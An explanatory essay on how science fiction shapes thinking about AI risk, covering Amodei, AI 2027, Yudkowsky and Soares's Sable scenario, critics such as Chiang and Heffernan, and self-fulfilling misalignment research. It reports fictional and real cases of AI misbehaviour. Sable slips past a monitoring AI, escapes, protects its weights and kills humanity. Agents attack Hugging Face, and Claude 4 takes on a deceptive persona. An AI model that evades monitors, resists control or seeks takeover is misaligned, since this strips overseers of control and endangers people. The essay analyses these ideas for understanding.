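The dates fit Reed's version. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the order, including one in San Francisco in June where Biden told his guests to take as long as they needed. The film opened in American cinemas in July, so it did not introduce him to the subject, though it may have made it more vivid to him.

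The order also has little to do with machines that rebel. It made leading developers share their safety tests with the government, and covered labelling for AI-generated material, consumer protection, civil rights and workers. Reed said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program can copy a voice from a three-second recording. The Entity imitates voices too, so if the film did affect Biden, he may have been thinking about forgery as much as superintelligence.

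#### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses science fiction more deliberately in his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. According to Fortune (2026), the essay predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years, but Amodei writes only that such AI could arrive that soon and might take considerably longer.

Amodei opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*. An astronomer who may be chosen to meet aliens says she would ask them how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes we had their answer. He takes his title from the scene and uses it to set a mood, but he doesn't use it as evidence.

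A few paragraphs later, Amodei criticises people who talked about AI risk in 2023 and 2024 in "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thinks they demanded extreme measures without enough evidence and helped cause a political backlash. The blogger Zvi replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that a future with powerful AI is bound to sound like science fiction, and that Amodei had opened his own essay with *Contact*.

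The retort is partly fair. Amodei could answer that he objects to using a frightening style in place of evidence, and that an opening anecdote is harmless. But he also titles his section on disobedient AI "I'm sorry, Dave", which is what HAL says when it refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. A reader will expect a machine that kills to protect itself and its mission. The section mostly argues that the risk is messier than that. Amodei rejects the claim that training must make AI systems seek power, and worries more about strange states of mind that nobody foresees. For example, an AI might conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. He also suspects that stories of rebellious machines, which AI systems read in training, could encourage them to rebel.

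He then describes his own scenario, in which 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and can take ten actions for every one of ours. He asks readers what would worry them about this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if they were national security advisers. His own list includes the country's intentions, its use by terrorists or a dictator, and mass unemployment.

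Amodei's scenario of a "country" of geniuses has no plot. He says that "we don't need a specific narrow story" to see the danger, and leaving one out protects his argument from readers who find a particular step unlikely. But the word "country" encourages people to think about AI in terms of national defence, because a country has a government and can have enemies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not belong to a country in this sense. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses might be anything from completely obedient to very alien in their motives.

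### Fiction written to make the case

Some people who worry about AI have written their own stories instead of arguing over *The Terminator*. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, doubted that realistic fiction about AI risk for a mass audience would be worth producing. The contributor thought it would cost a lot, and that the need for realism would make it harder to write something millions of people wanted to see.

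Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, opens his book *Smarter Than Us* (2014) with a comic scene in which Skynet sends a Terminator to destroy a program on a university laptop. The Terminator shoots its way in, and the program offers to help Skynet if the Terminator spares the laptop. The scene makes the program's bargaining seem more worrying than the Terminator's gun.

#### A paperclip machine with references

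Gwern Branwen wrote the short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) for readers who know something about machine learning. The title alludes to Clippy, the talking paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. In the story, a researcher at a large company has submitted a paper, and a reviewer asks for more thorough error bars. Annoyed, the researcher starts another large automated search for better AI models and leaves it running.

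One of the resulting models has read a great deal of internet text, including a discussion of Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips. It is good at predicting what such a character would do. It notices that Clippy's situation closely resembles its own and considers that it might be Clippy. The chance seems small, but the reward would be enormous if it were true, so the model begins to act as though it is Clippy. It then breaks out of the company's computers.

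Branwen linked to research papers throughout the story so that sceptical readers could check whether a given step was possible. The plot is essentially a series of steps drawn from these papers that ends badly. The story has no villain, and none of its characters makes an obviously reckless decision.

Readers may not remember the references. In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone trying to find the story again recalled a programmer who pressed Enter and let something run overnight, and an AI that hacked its way onto the internet and got up to no good. That summarizes the opening accurately, but it would also fit many thrillers. This is only one reader, though, and they did remember that the disaster began with routine work.

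#### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast, and chose to tell it as a story because that forced them to be specific. They wrote the first period, then what would follow from it, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. In the first ending they finished, nearly everyone dies. They added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful path from similar beginnings.

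This method can expose gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. A novelist or forecaster who writes about rival AI systems colluding has to decide what they would agree on and how each would know that the other was keeping its word, while an essayist can say only that they might collude. The treaty and the special chips came into the story because these details had to be worked out. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, so that people who disagreed would have to be equally specific.

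One contributor to *AI 2027* later said he joined because the team had learned to write about superintelligence without sounding like bad science fiction. He thought such a story should feel almost ordinary once the reader accepts the technology. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems gradually acquire the wrong goals during development, and companies release them for the usual commercial reasons. People then hand over the economy bit by bit because it is profitable. The contributor has an obvious interest in praising the story. It also isn't entirely free of melodrama, since the darker ending contains a secret bargain and a biological attack.

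#### Sable

He was much less happy with the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of the book is argument, but the middle part tells how an AI called Sable destroys humanity, which the authors present as one example of what could happen.

The makers of Sable, an AI, have found a technique that makes it more intelligent the more processors it runs on. They test it on hard mathematical problems, using all their processors for several hours, while a smaller AI watches for dangerous thoughts. Sable gradually finds a way of thinking that the smaller AI does not recognise, and decides to escape. The company plans to release only a weaker version, so Sable arranges for its own aims to survive in that version.

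Copies of the public version find one another and steal the original. They pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency and recruit people, including some who believe that Sable is their boyfriend. Sable could kill everybody with a disease, but then nobody would keep its power stations running. Sable instead releases a virus that seems like a mild cold and, a month later, causes an average of twelve different cancers. Governments give Sable vast computing power to look for cures, and let AI do the work of the sick. When Sable no longer needs people, it either kills them or lets them die from the heat of its factories.

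The cures are a good example of what Vinge called "helpful advice". People can see that relying on Sable is risky, but they will die sooner if they refuse. The virus storyline also covers how a machine survives the loss of the people who maintain it, which is missing from the *Terminator* films.

The reviewer from *AI 2027* thought the story weakened Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He called it needlessly dramatic and felt that every twist gave readers another chance to decide the whole thing was crazy. He objected mainly to the technique that suddenly makes Sable more intelligent. As far as he knew, nothing like it existed, and the plot depended on it to take one AI from harmless to deadly before anyone noticed. If Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a jump likely, he wrote, this is where they disagree with more moderate people, and they should have argued for it at length.

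This is a serious criticism of the story as persuasion, but it also shows that scenarios can reveal differences that general arguments obscure. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with *AI 2027* that AI could kill everyone, and a reader of their general arguments might not see much difference between them. But in *AI 2027*, developers have months to catch a problem and several chances to act, whereas Sable's makers have one night.

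*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, written by a reader with a background in social science and national security, also questions Sable's desire to survive. The first part of the book had convinced the reviewer that an AI would have strange desires nobody could predict, but the story then gave Sable a very predictable one. The reviewer could not find an argument for this and wondered why an AI indifferent to human survival would not be indifferent to its own.

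A story can show a machine protecting itself, but a reader who doesn't already know why it would do so sees only an assumption. People who replied to the review explained the reason, instrumental convergence, an argument Yudkowsky had been making for many years. One of them recommended a ten-minute video about it.

The reviewer also asked what would survive. Sable cares about its "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, and all its copies work together to preserve them. The reviewer compared weights to DNA and pointed out that identical twins do not automatically cooperate, and that few people would agree to die just because a clone would replace them. The Hugging Face agents, nearly all of them copies of one model, did cooperate, though that doesn't show they cared about their weights.

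A machine desperate to protect its weights might have to attack early, before its makers retrained it and while people could still win. The story avoids this by making Sable strong enough from the start. The reviewer thought a failed attack would at least give people solid evidence of the danger. Others answered that people might win one fight and still face a stronger machine later.

The book somewhat changed the mind of the reviewer, who had considered human extinction by AI far-fetched and had suspected companies of promoting the idea to advertise their products. By the end the reviewer was unsure, and would have pressed a button that paused AI development without side effects. The review credits the argument that nobody knows how close we are to a dangerous system, and the evident sincerity of two authors whose proposals would cost the industry money. The reviewer found the parables often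 distracting and thought the best passages were about the odd behaviour of real AI systems.

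## What can a story establish about real AI?

Yudkowsky warned against arguing from stories in 2007, eighteen years before he and Soares published the story of Sable. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he says that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears is a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The people who mention them know that the stories are made up, but Yudkowsky thinks they still reason about the events as if somebody had observed them.

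He calls this error *generalization from fictional evidence*. Suppose someone asks what would happen if we built a very intelligent machine, and a listener objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The listener is arguing as if that war had really happened, perhaps on another planet. Yet the listener doesn't take the film for a prophecy, and its viewers did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the series.

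Yudkowsky himself once made the mistake of treating a novel as evidence. He was discussing whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, and someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç was fictional and had never had any. Vinge had decided to write him that way, and may or may not have done so because he thought it likely.

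A novel is some evidence of what its author believes, and Vinge's beliefs about superintelligence are worth considering because he thought about the subject for decades. But his essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" is a better source for his opinion than his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, because in the novel he changed the physics of the galaxy in a way that lets human beings still matter to the plot.

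### Why plots make poor forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know what will happen can divide the probability among several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates the alternative with a hero who creeps into an alien spaceship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%, and something else with 5%. Nobody would read a whole book written this way, so novelists supply definite details, down to the colour of a character's earrings. Readers then refer to the whole collection of details by a short name such as "*The Matrix*", as if it were a single idea.

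Details also make a scenario feel more likely, although each one is another thing that could turn out false. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, for any reason. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and this group gave a higher probability. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

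A familiar story also narrows what people consider. Yudkowsky explains this with *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. Picking out one scenario from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the field to four. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to find a scenario worth asking about. A person who starts by asking whether AIs will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is using a scenario that the film's writers chose because it was exciting.

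*The Matrix* makes people think of two armies and ask which will win, so they are less likely to ask how many kinds of artificial mind are possible, or how much depends on the way people build the first one. Similarly, *Star Trek* viewers tend to wonder whether brain implants would turn us into the Borg, a cold, heavy-footed race of people joined to machines. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has ever seen a real Borg, so this stereotype is based on no cases.

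He also claims that even a glimpse of a word can strongly influence people's estimates, and infers that a two-hour film must do great damage. This is the weakest part of the essay. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known experiments of that kind, and watching a film is rather different from glimpsing a word. The rest of his argument doesn't need the claim, because treating an invented event as a precedent is a mistake even if it changes nobody's mind.

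### Futures that nobody would film

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already described a related error, *good-story bias*. If people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the chance of events that make a good story and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. He thought this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

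The remedy for good-story bias is to trust exciting scenarios less and boring ones more. Bostrom suggested that this might raise one's estimate of the total risk of extinction, which is reasonable if stories mostly exaggerate our chance of winning. But some boring futures are not disasters. In one that Vinge mentioned, progress in hardware levels off and the world has some very powerful computers that never become aware. That would also make a dull story, so the same correction raises our estimate of its probability too. Good-story bias is therefore a reason to distrust the *Terminator* version of events, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is higher or lower than people think.

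Experience can mislead people as well. In *Cognitive biases*, Yudkowsky notes that when a society prevents regular minor floods, people build on the flood plain, and the rare major flood then does far more damage. They assume that no hazard will be worse than the ones they have experienced. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people who relied only on experience and ignored all fictional disasters would probably underestimate the risk.

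### How likely is a whole plot?

A story can be unlikely even when every step in it is believable. Suppose an AI takes over the world in ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The whole story then has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8¹⁰). Even if each step were 90% likely, the chance would be only 35%. A reader who finds every step believable may still feel that the whole story is about as believable as its parts.

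This is a good reason to doubt any particular story, but it gives little reason to doubt the outcome, which may come about in other ways. Suppose there are twelve possible routes to an AI takeover, no two of which can both happen, and each has a 4% chance. Each story is then 96% likely to be false, yet the chance of a takeover is 12 × 4%, or 48%. Proving one route impossible lowers that chance only to about 46%, because the lost 4% is spread across all the remaining possibilities, including the other eleven routes.

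The probabilities can be added only because the routes exclude one another. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%. Whether the routes share an assumption matters more. All twelve might require, for example, that a machine can conceal its plans from its makers for months. If this were shown to be half as likely as everyone had thought, each route would fall to about 2% and the total to about 24%. An objection to an assumption that all the stories share therefore lowers the total much more than an objection to a plot twist in one of them.

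Critics of Sable's sudden leap in intelligence were right that the plot fails without it, but *AI 2027* reaches a similar ending with no such leap. This also supports Amodei's remark that he does not need one specific story, though he would still need some reason to think the routes are likely. The example's 4% for each route is invented, and writing twelve stories does not show whether it is closer to the truth than 0.4%, which would make the total less than 5%.

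### What a story can do

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, answered Yudkowsky in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*. He agrees that fiction provides little evidence, but says it can provide insight. People have limited time and often fail to think of a possibility. A story can point it out, and they can then judge it on other grounds. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no use for such insight, because it would already have considered every possibility and worked out all the consequences of what it knew.

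Dai's example is a work of fiction from 1992, probably *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which he says greatly influenced his life. One lesson he drew from it seems to have been about making computers more secure, since a commenter disputes that lesson. The commenter thinks no security would stop a superintelligence, and imagines one sent back to the 1940s, when it would have no other computers to attack. It gives government scientists instructions for ten brilliant weapons, so they trust its eleventh set of instructions too.

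The reply is also fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a machine would succeed. But it raises a possibility that a security engineer might miss, that people could carry out a machine's plans because its earlier advice worked. Researchers could investigate whether real scientists would be that trusting. Dai's lesson may be wrong or incomplete, but the story was still useful if it gave him a question worth asking.

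#### Showing that something is possible

Stories are also good at refuting claims that something could never happen. "With Folded Hands" gives a counterexample to the claim that a machine ordered to protect people could not harm them. Almost anything people enjoy could injure them, so a sufficiently strict guardian would forbid it. A reader can check that this follows from the order without believing that the story's humanoids exist or that anyone will build them.

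Another of Dai's commenters compares fiction to thought experiments in physics, which describe situations nobody has set up and still show what a theory implies. The comparison works when a story follows from its own assumptions. But a skilful writer can make an impossible event seem coherent, as the time travel in *The Terminator* seems to most of its audience. In Vinge's novel, messages that are intelligent programs take over a communications site, and he doesn't explain in detail how. Readers can accept this for the sake of the plot without learning whether any message could do it.

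#### Making an argument understood

A film can help someone follow an abstract argument. In the same discussion, a commenter says he got his early notion of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently from the T-1000, the shape-changing robot in *Terminator 2*. He thinks this later helped him understand a process that moves towards a result without a human kind of mind.

He also noticed where the plot was unrealistic. An efficient T-1000 would have killed John Connor the moment it had a clear view of him, and Skynet could have sent a nuclear bomb instead of a robot. The commenter used the story sensibly, keeping the idea and discarding the events the film needed only to last two hours.

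Readers cannot always easily tell a useful perspective from a misleading one. Someone else in the discussion first thought George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had given him an amazingly useful new perspective, but later decided it had made him overly paranoid. Another participant objected that in a sane world people would learn about the future from serious analysis, not from settings chosen to make a story entertaining. The person he was answering agreed, but added that without fiction most people would never have come across these ideas. Both remarks seem right, and together they suggest that fiction is a reasonable way to encounter an idea, as long as readers keep thinking about it afterwards.

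*Learning from counterfactuals*, another response to Dai, describes a further use. It recounts personal reactions to imagined disasters and says that they still inform present decisions. Readers of Vinge might similarly notice how willing they were to go along with the Straumers until it was too late. This would teach them something about themselves, and perhaps about other people, but nothing about real AI.

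### "That's just science fiction"

If a story can't show that a danger is real, it can't show that the danger is unreal either. People sometimes say we should worry about the harm AI does now and ignore extinction by AI because the idea comes from science fiction. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, a short forum post, replies that many of the present harms appeared in science fiction too.

The post's best example is Damon Knight's story "Thing of Beauty" (1958), in which a man finds a machine that draws well, enters one of its pictures in a competition under a nephew's name, and wins. In 2022 a picture made with the program Midjourney won a blue ribbon at the Colorado State Fair. Isaac Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World", also from 1958, depicts predictive policing. A computer forecasts a murder. Officials put a man under house arrest without telling him what he is suspected of planning,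 and the arrest makes the crime more likely.

A third example, the 1953 comic "Judgment Day", is a much looser analogy. Its robots treat one another differently according to the colour of their outer casing. The comic is an allegory about human racism and has little to do with a program that unfairly turns down loan applications.

The examples refute the simple argument that whatever appears in science fiction will not happen. A commenter under the post thinks few people argue this. In his version of the argument, nobody can see extinction coming or describe a path to it that uses only well-understood phenomena, so anyone who thinks it is imminent is probably treating science fiction as a guide. The genre is also full of faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity, none of which is close to happening. The post picks out successes, and one would have to count the failures too to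 learn how often such ideas come true.

The commenter's version is a much better argument because it depends on a factual question, whether a path to superintelligence exists. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, takes roughly this position in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He says that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that doing so would take many key inventions beyond making language models larger. He attributes the attack on Hugging Face to negligence, and compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway hoping that one of them will not crash.

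Newport also dismisses the idea that AI will design better AI, calling it a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. The idea's age doesn't count against it, and Good gave a reason for it that Newport does not address here. Newport's claim about missing inventions is a more serious objection. One of his readers replied that the best models scored less than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September.

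Another reader replied that such tests are self-contained checks of knowledge and do not measure raw intelligence. Even so, if the first reader is right about the scores, such fast progress makes it harder to justify Newport's confidence that many key inventions are missing, although solving puzzles is far short of superintelligence.

### Heffernan: a satire taken literally

In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023) argues that the fear of superintelligence began with a misreading of fiction. Turing and Good introduced the fear to computer science, and she traces their speculations to novels. Turing cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in two papers. The book is a satire, and Butler called its argument about evolving machines a "specious misuse of analogy". His Erewhonians argue for several years over whether to spare a mangle, a device with rollers for pressing clothes.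 Heffernan believes that Turing took the joke literally, and that wealthy donors later paid for institutes that made the idea respectable.

She also suggests why people in the industry believe it. In her view, AI companies use enormous resources and treat nature, including human beings, as something to exploit. Their leaders cannot admit responsibility for the damage, so they unconsciously replace that responsibility with a fear of rogue machines. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, warns that a cleverer machine would manipulate us, she thinks he is attributing our own violence to it. She contrasts such warnings with the work of climate scientists, who have spent decades collecting measurements. Meanwhile, she argues, money that could have gone into railways, heat pumps and tree planting has gone into machines inspired by fiction.

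Heffernan is right about Butler's tone and that the evidence for climate change is far better than the evidence that a superintelligence would kill us. But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the ring structure of benzene, and chemists accept the structure because of their experiments. In the passage Heffernan quotes, Turing also gives reasons that do not come from *Erewhon*. He says that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Good's case for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a novel either. These arguments may fail, but a critic has to find the mistake in them.

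Hinton also argues from the real world rather than from fiction. He says there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. This is a rather weak guide to AI, though, because in most of the familiar cases the less intelligent side did not build the more intelligent one.

The claim about unconscious motives is hard to test. It might be true of some executives, but it seems less true of worried people who want the industry to slow down, because a slower industry would presumably build fewer data centres and do less of the damage that concerns Heffernan. Carbon emissions and superintelligence could both be dangerous, and governments can deal with more than one problem at a time. One would have to measure whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms.

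Heffernan also uses fiction to make a point about the real industry. She compares Domin, the factory director in *R.U.R.* who promises a world without poverty or work, to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who promises abundance. She calls this reading fiction analytically, and the comparison is a good one. But readers need evidence from outside Čapek's play to know what happens to real companies, just as they need evidence from outside *Erewhon* to know what happens to real machines.

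### Chiang: a devil in their own image

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different accusation in a BuzzFeed essay in December 2017. *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), a blog post, reprints long passages from it. Chiang begins with an example from the businessman Elon Musk, in which an AI tasked with picking strawberries destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang notes that this AI grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, as every technology start-up wishes it could.

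Chiang used to find it odd that a superintelligence could solve problems no human could, yet not consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations behave this way. Their leaders are capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Chiang concludes that billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they do so themselves. He says they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", a line that Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) also quotes.

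Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered him in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies resemble an unaligned superintelligence, because both would pursue one thing relentlessly while ignoring most of what people value. The people at Facebook know that its users enjoy spending time with friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander argues that the resemblance is no reason to think such a superintelligence cannot exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he points out, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible.

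He adds that one can explain away any theory as a projection. For example, one could say that physicists believe in black holes because they work among superstars who absorb their universities' resources. The history is also wrong, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the modern argument before Silicon Valley's billionaires took an interest. Good and Turing had made an earlier one before Silicon Valley existed in anything like its present form.

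Alexander's reply defeats the inference from projection but, as some of his readers complained, it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. They also supplied part of the missing argument. Chiang says the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could just as well describe a mathematician who spends all its time on abstract theorems. One reader answered that if he cared only about theorems and had enough power, he would turn the atoms of other people's bodies into more brain, which is an example of instrumental convergence. Another pointed out that a harmless mathematician in one laboratory wouldn't stop a different machine elsewhere.

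The most useful comments defend Chiang. Several readers thought he was really writing about capitalism and arguing that it is dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI. That argument would show that AI is safe only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. One of these readers also argued that the companies most likely to build a superintelligence put money first, so their incentives affect what kind of machine it will be. On that reading, Chiang identified one cause of the risk while trying to explain why people imagine it.

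### Testing the Blight

Comparing the Blight with real AI is a fair way to look for dangers, as long as the evidence for each point comes from outside the novel. Some similarities matter much more than others, so counting them would be a mistake. It matters a great deal whether anyone could stop the Blight, for example, but not that it is billions of years old.

| Feature | In the novel | What independent evidence says |
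|---|---|---|
| Origin | Researchers follow recipes from an ancient archive and build a mind that already has its own purpose | *Contradicts* the archive; *supports* the idea that builders can get behaviour they did not intend |
| Goals | Survival and permanent dominion | *Leaves open* whether a superintelligence would seek them |
| Growth | About a year of quiet growth, then completion within seconds | *Contradicts* seconds for present methods; *leaves open* runaway improvement |
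| Spread | Through networks, trusted equipment and the bodies of other beings | *Supports* the first two in part; nothing supports the third |
| Limits | The local physics decides how intelligent a machine can be | *Contradicts* the Zones; *leaves open* how high the real limits are |
| Rescue | Unknown beings beyond the Powers answer a call for help | Nothing supports it |

*LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* (2026) draws a parallel between the High Lab and AI companies. Unlike the Straumers, the companies have some influence over their machines' goals, but they do not control them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI did not want them to.

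The evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have is mostly the argument from instrumental convergence, which nobody has been able to test on a superintelligence. The Hugging Face agents were trying to do well in an exercise and showed no sign of trying to rule anything. The novel adds no evidence, because Vinge just tells the reader that the Blight wants dominion.

Companies today take months to train an AI on large amounts of hardware, so their methods do not support the idea of growth within seconds. Chiang also doubts the broader idea of an intelligence explosion. In a later essay for *The New Yorker*, described in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argues that the idea becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions.

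How capable such machines could become depends largely on whether each improvement is harder than the last. If every machine could design a successor 50% more capable than itself, the tenth successor would be nearly 58 times as capable as the original. If the gain instead halved each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, no successor would be more than about 2.4 times as capable as the original. Good's argument shows that improvement could continue but does not establish which pattern it would follow.

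Vinge's depiction of how a hostile program spreads has held up better. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while showing the operators normal readings, much as the Blight deceives the researchers through their own cameras. But Stuxnet was small and had no intelligence of its own. The largest AI models need specialised hardware, so they could not run on most of the computers they might break into.

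A reader of Newport's post asked how a program without a body could kill everyone. Another reader replied that it could shut off electricity, water and communications, after which food would run out within weeks, and recommended a novel on the subject. People do depend on these systems, and it's reasonable to worry about attacks on them. But the novel is no evidence that a machine would attempt such an attack or that the attack would succeed.

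The Zones are the part of the book that real physics most clearly contradicts. Astronomers have found no sign that the laws of nature change with distance from the centre of the galaxy. Machines do face limits on energy, materials and signal speed, and some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is. None of these limits is known to stop machine intelligence at about the human level.

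Another of Newport's readers thought that mathematics rules out superintelligence. He relied on Gödel's theorem, according to which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. He argued that people can sometimes see what to do about such a statement, so a machine would always need human help and could not be superintelligent. This defines a superintelligent machine as one that never needs help with anything. A machine far better than people at physics, business and war could be just as dangerous even if it left a few statements undecided.

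Nobody has found an older superintelligence that might rescue us, or anything like Countermeasure. The nearest real equivalent is cutting the power to the data centres where an AI runs, which people can do as long as they know where it is and still control the switches. Unlike the people of Tines' World, they would have to do this themselves, preferably before hospitals and power stations depend on the same machines.

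## What effects have such stories had on people and on AI systems?

A story can change behaviour without being evidence of anything. If voters picture Skynet whenever they hear about military software, *The Terminator* may affect policy however unlikely its plot is. Language models also learn from text that includes these stories, so a model might come to act like the machines in them.

### Films and "killer robots"

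Activists who want a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons complain that this term frightens the public with fiction. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the complaint in a survey experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, so that films would be on their minds. Across the whole sample, neither the order of the questions nor the phrase "killer robots" significantly changed opinions of autonomous weapons. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for a ban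 campaign was the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it in duller terms.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. But this was true only of the keenest viewers. The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, and people who enjoy such films may differ from others in many ways that affect their views of weapons. The effect of answering the film questions first is better evidence, because Young and Carpenter decided who did so. But the keenest viewers were a small part of the sample, and a result that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke.

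Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who fear these weapons fear the weapons themselves. When they asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction. This is plausible, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a difference of about six percentage points between them. Being asked about a film also influences people much less than watching it, and a reminder of *The Terminator* may do little to people who have known its plot for thirty years.

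*"Scary Robots"* (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, surveyed about 1,100 people in Britain on how they felt about eight common visions of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. The fearful ones included an uprising and people becoming obsolete. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer life, aroused more excitement than concern. The survey showed which visions worry people, but not whether fiction caused the worry, since someone can fear losing a job to a machine without having read a novel about it.

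Both studies date from before millions of people talked to chatbots every day, when most of what the public knew about AI came from films and news. Surveys published in 2022 found that how much science fiction people watch predicts their attitudes to AI, but this is also a correlation. To measure an effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch either *Terminator 2* or a similar thriller without an AI, then question them again some weeks later.

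Political scientists have tested the effects of dystopian fiction in general. In three experiments, *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although many had assumed they would. Fiction can therefore change what people believe, but perhaps not the beliefs that critics of "scaremongering" would think to measure.

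### How a story could affect a language model

A language model begins as a program that predicts text. In *pretraining*, its developers run it on an enormous amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers whenever it predicts the next word badly. To predict dialogue well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters behave, because a friendly robot and a murderous one will finish the same sentence differently.

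The makers then turn this program into an assistant through *post-training*, in which they show it good answers and reward it for producing similar ones. But the assistant is still an AI character, and the model has already learned from pretraining how AI characters tend to behave. In situations that post-training did not cover, the model may fall back on those patterns. If most of the AIs in its pretraining text resist being switched off, it may predict that the assistant will resist too.

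The best-known statement of this idea is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, which Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published in March 2025. He warned that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals may make the model more likely to adopt bad goals. This hypothesis is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Turner proposed that researchers first build a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale, and then have a large company try the best ones.

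Under this hypothesis, a model can learn the behaviour without seeing any examples of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model whose training text included statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When researchers told the model that it was Latent's AI, it connected these two facts about the character, applied them to itself and answered in German.

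The hypothesis also covers nonfiction, and one of the clearest real cases involves research. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own earlier study, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take further steps to remove the behaviour.

When Turner spoke to Transformer, he still called the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour of real models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may look mainly for the behaviour they already expect, or the predictions may have helped to cause the misbehaviour.

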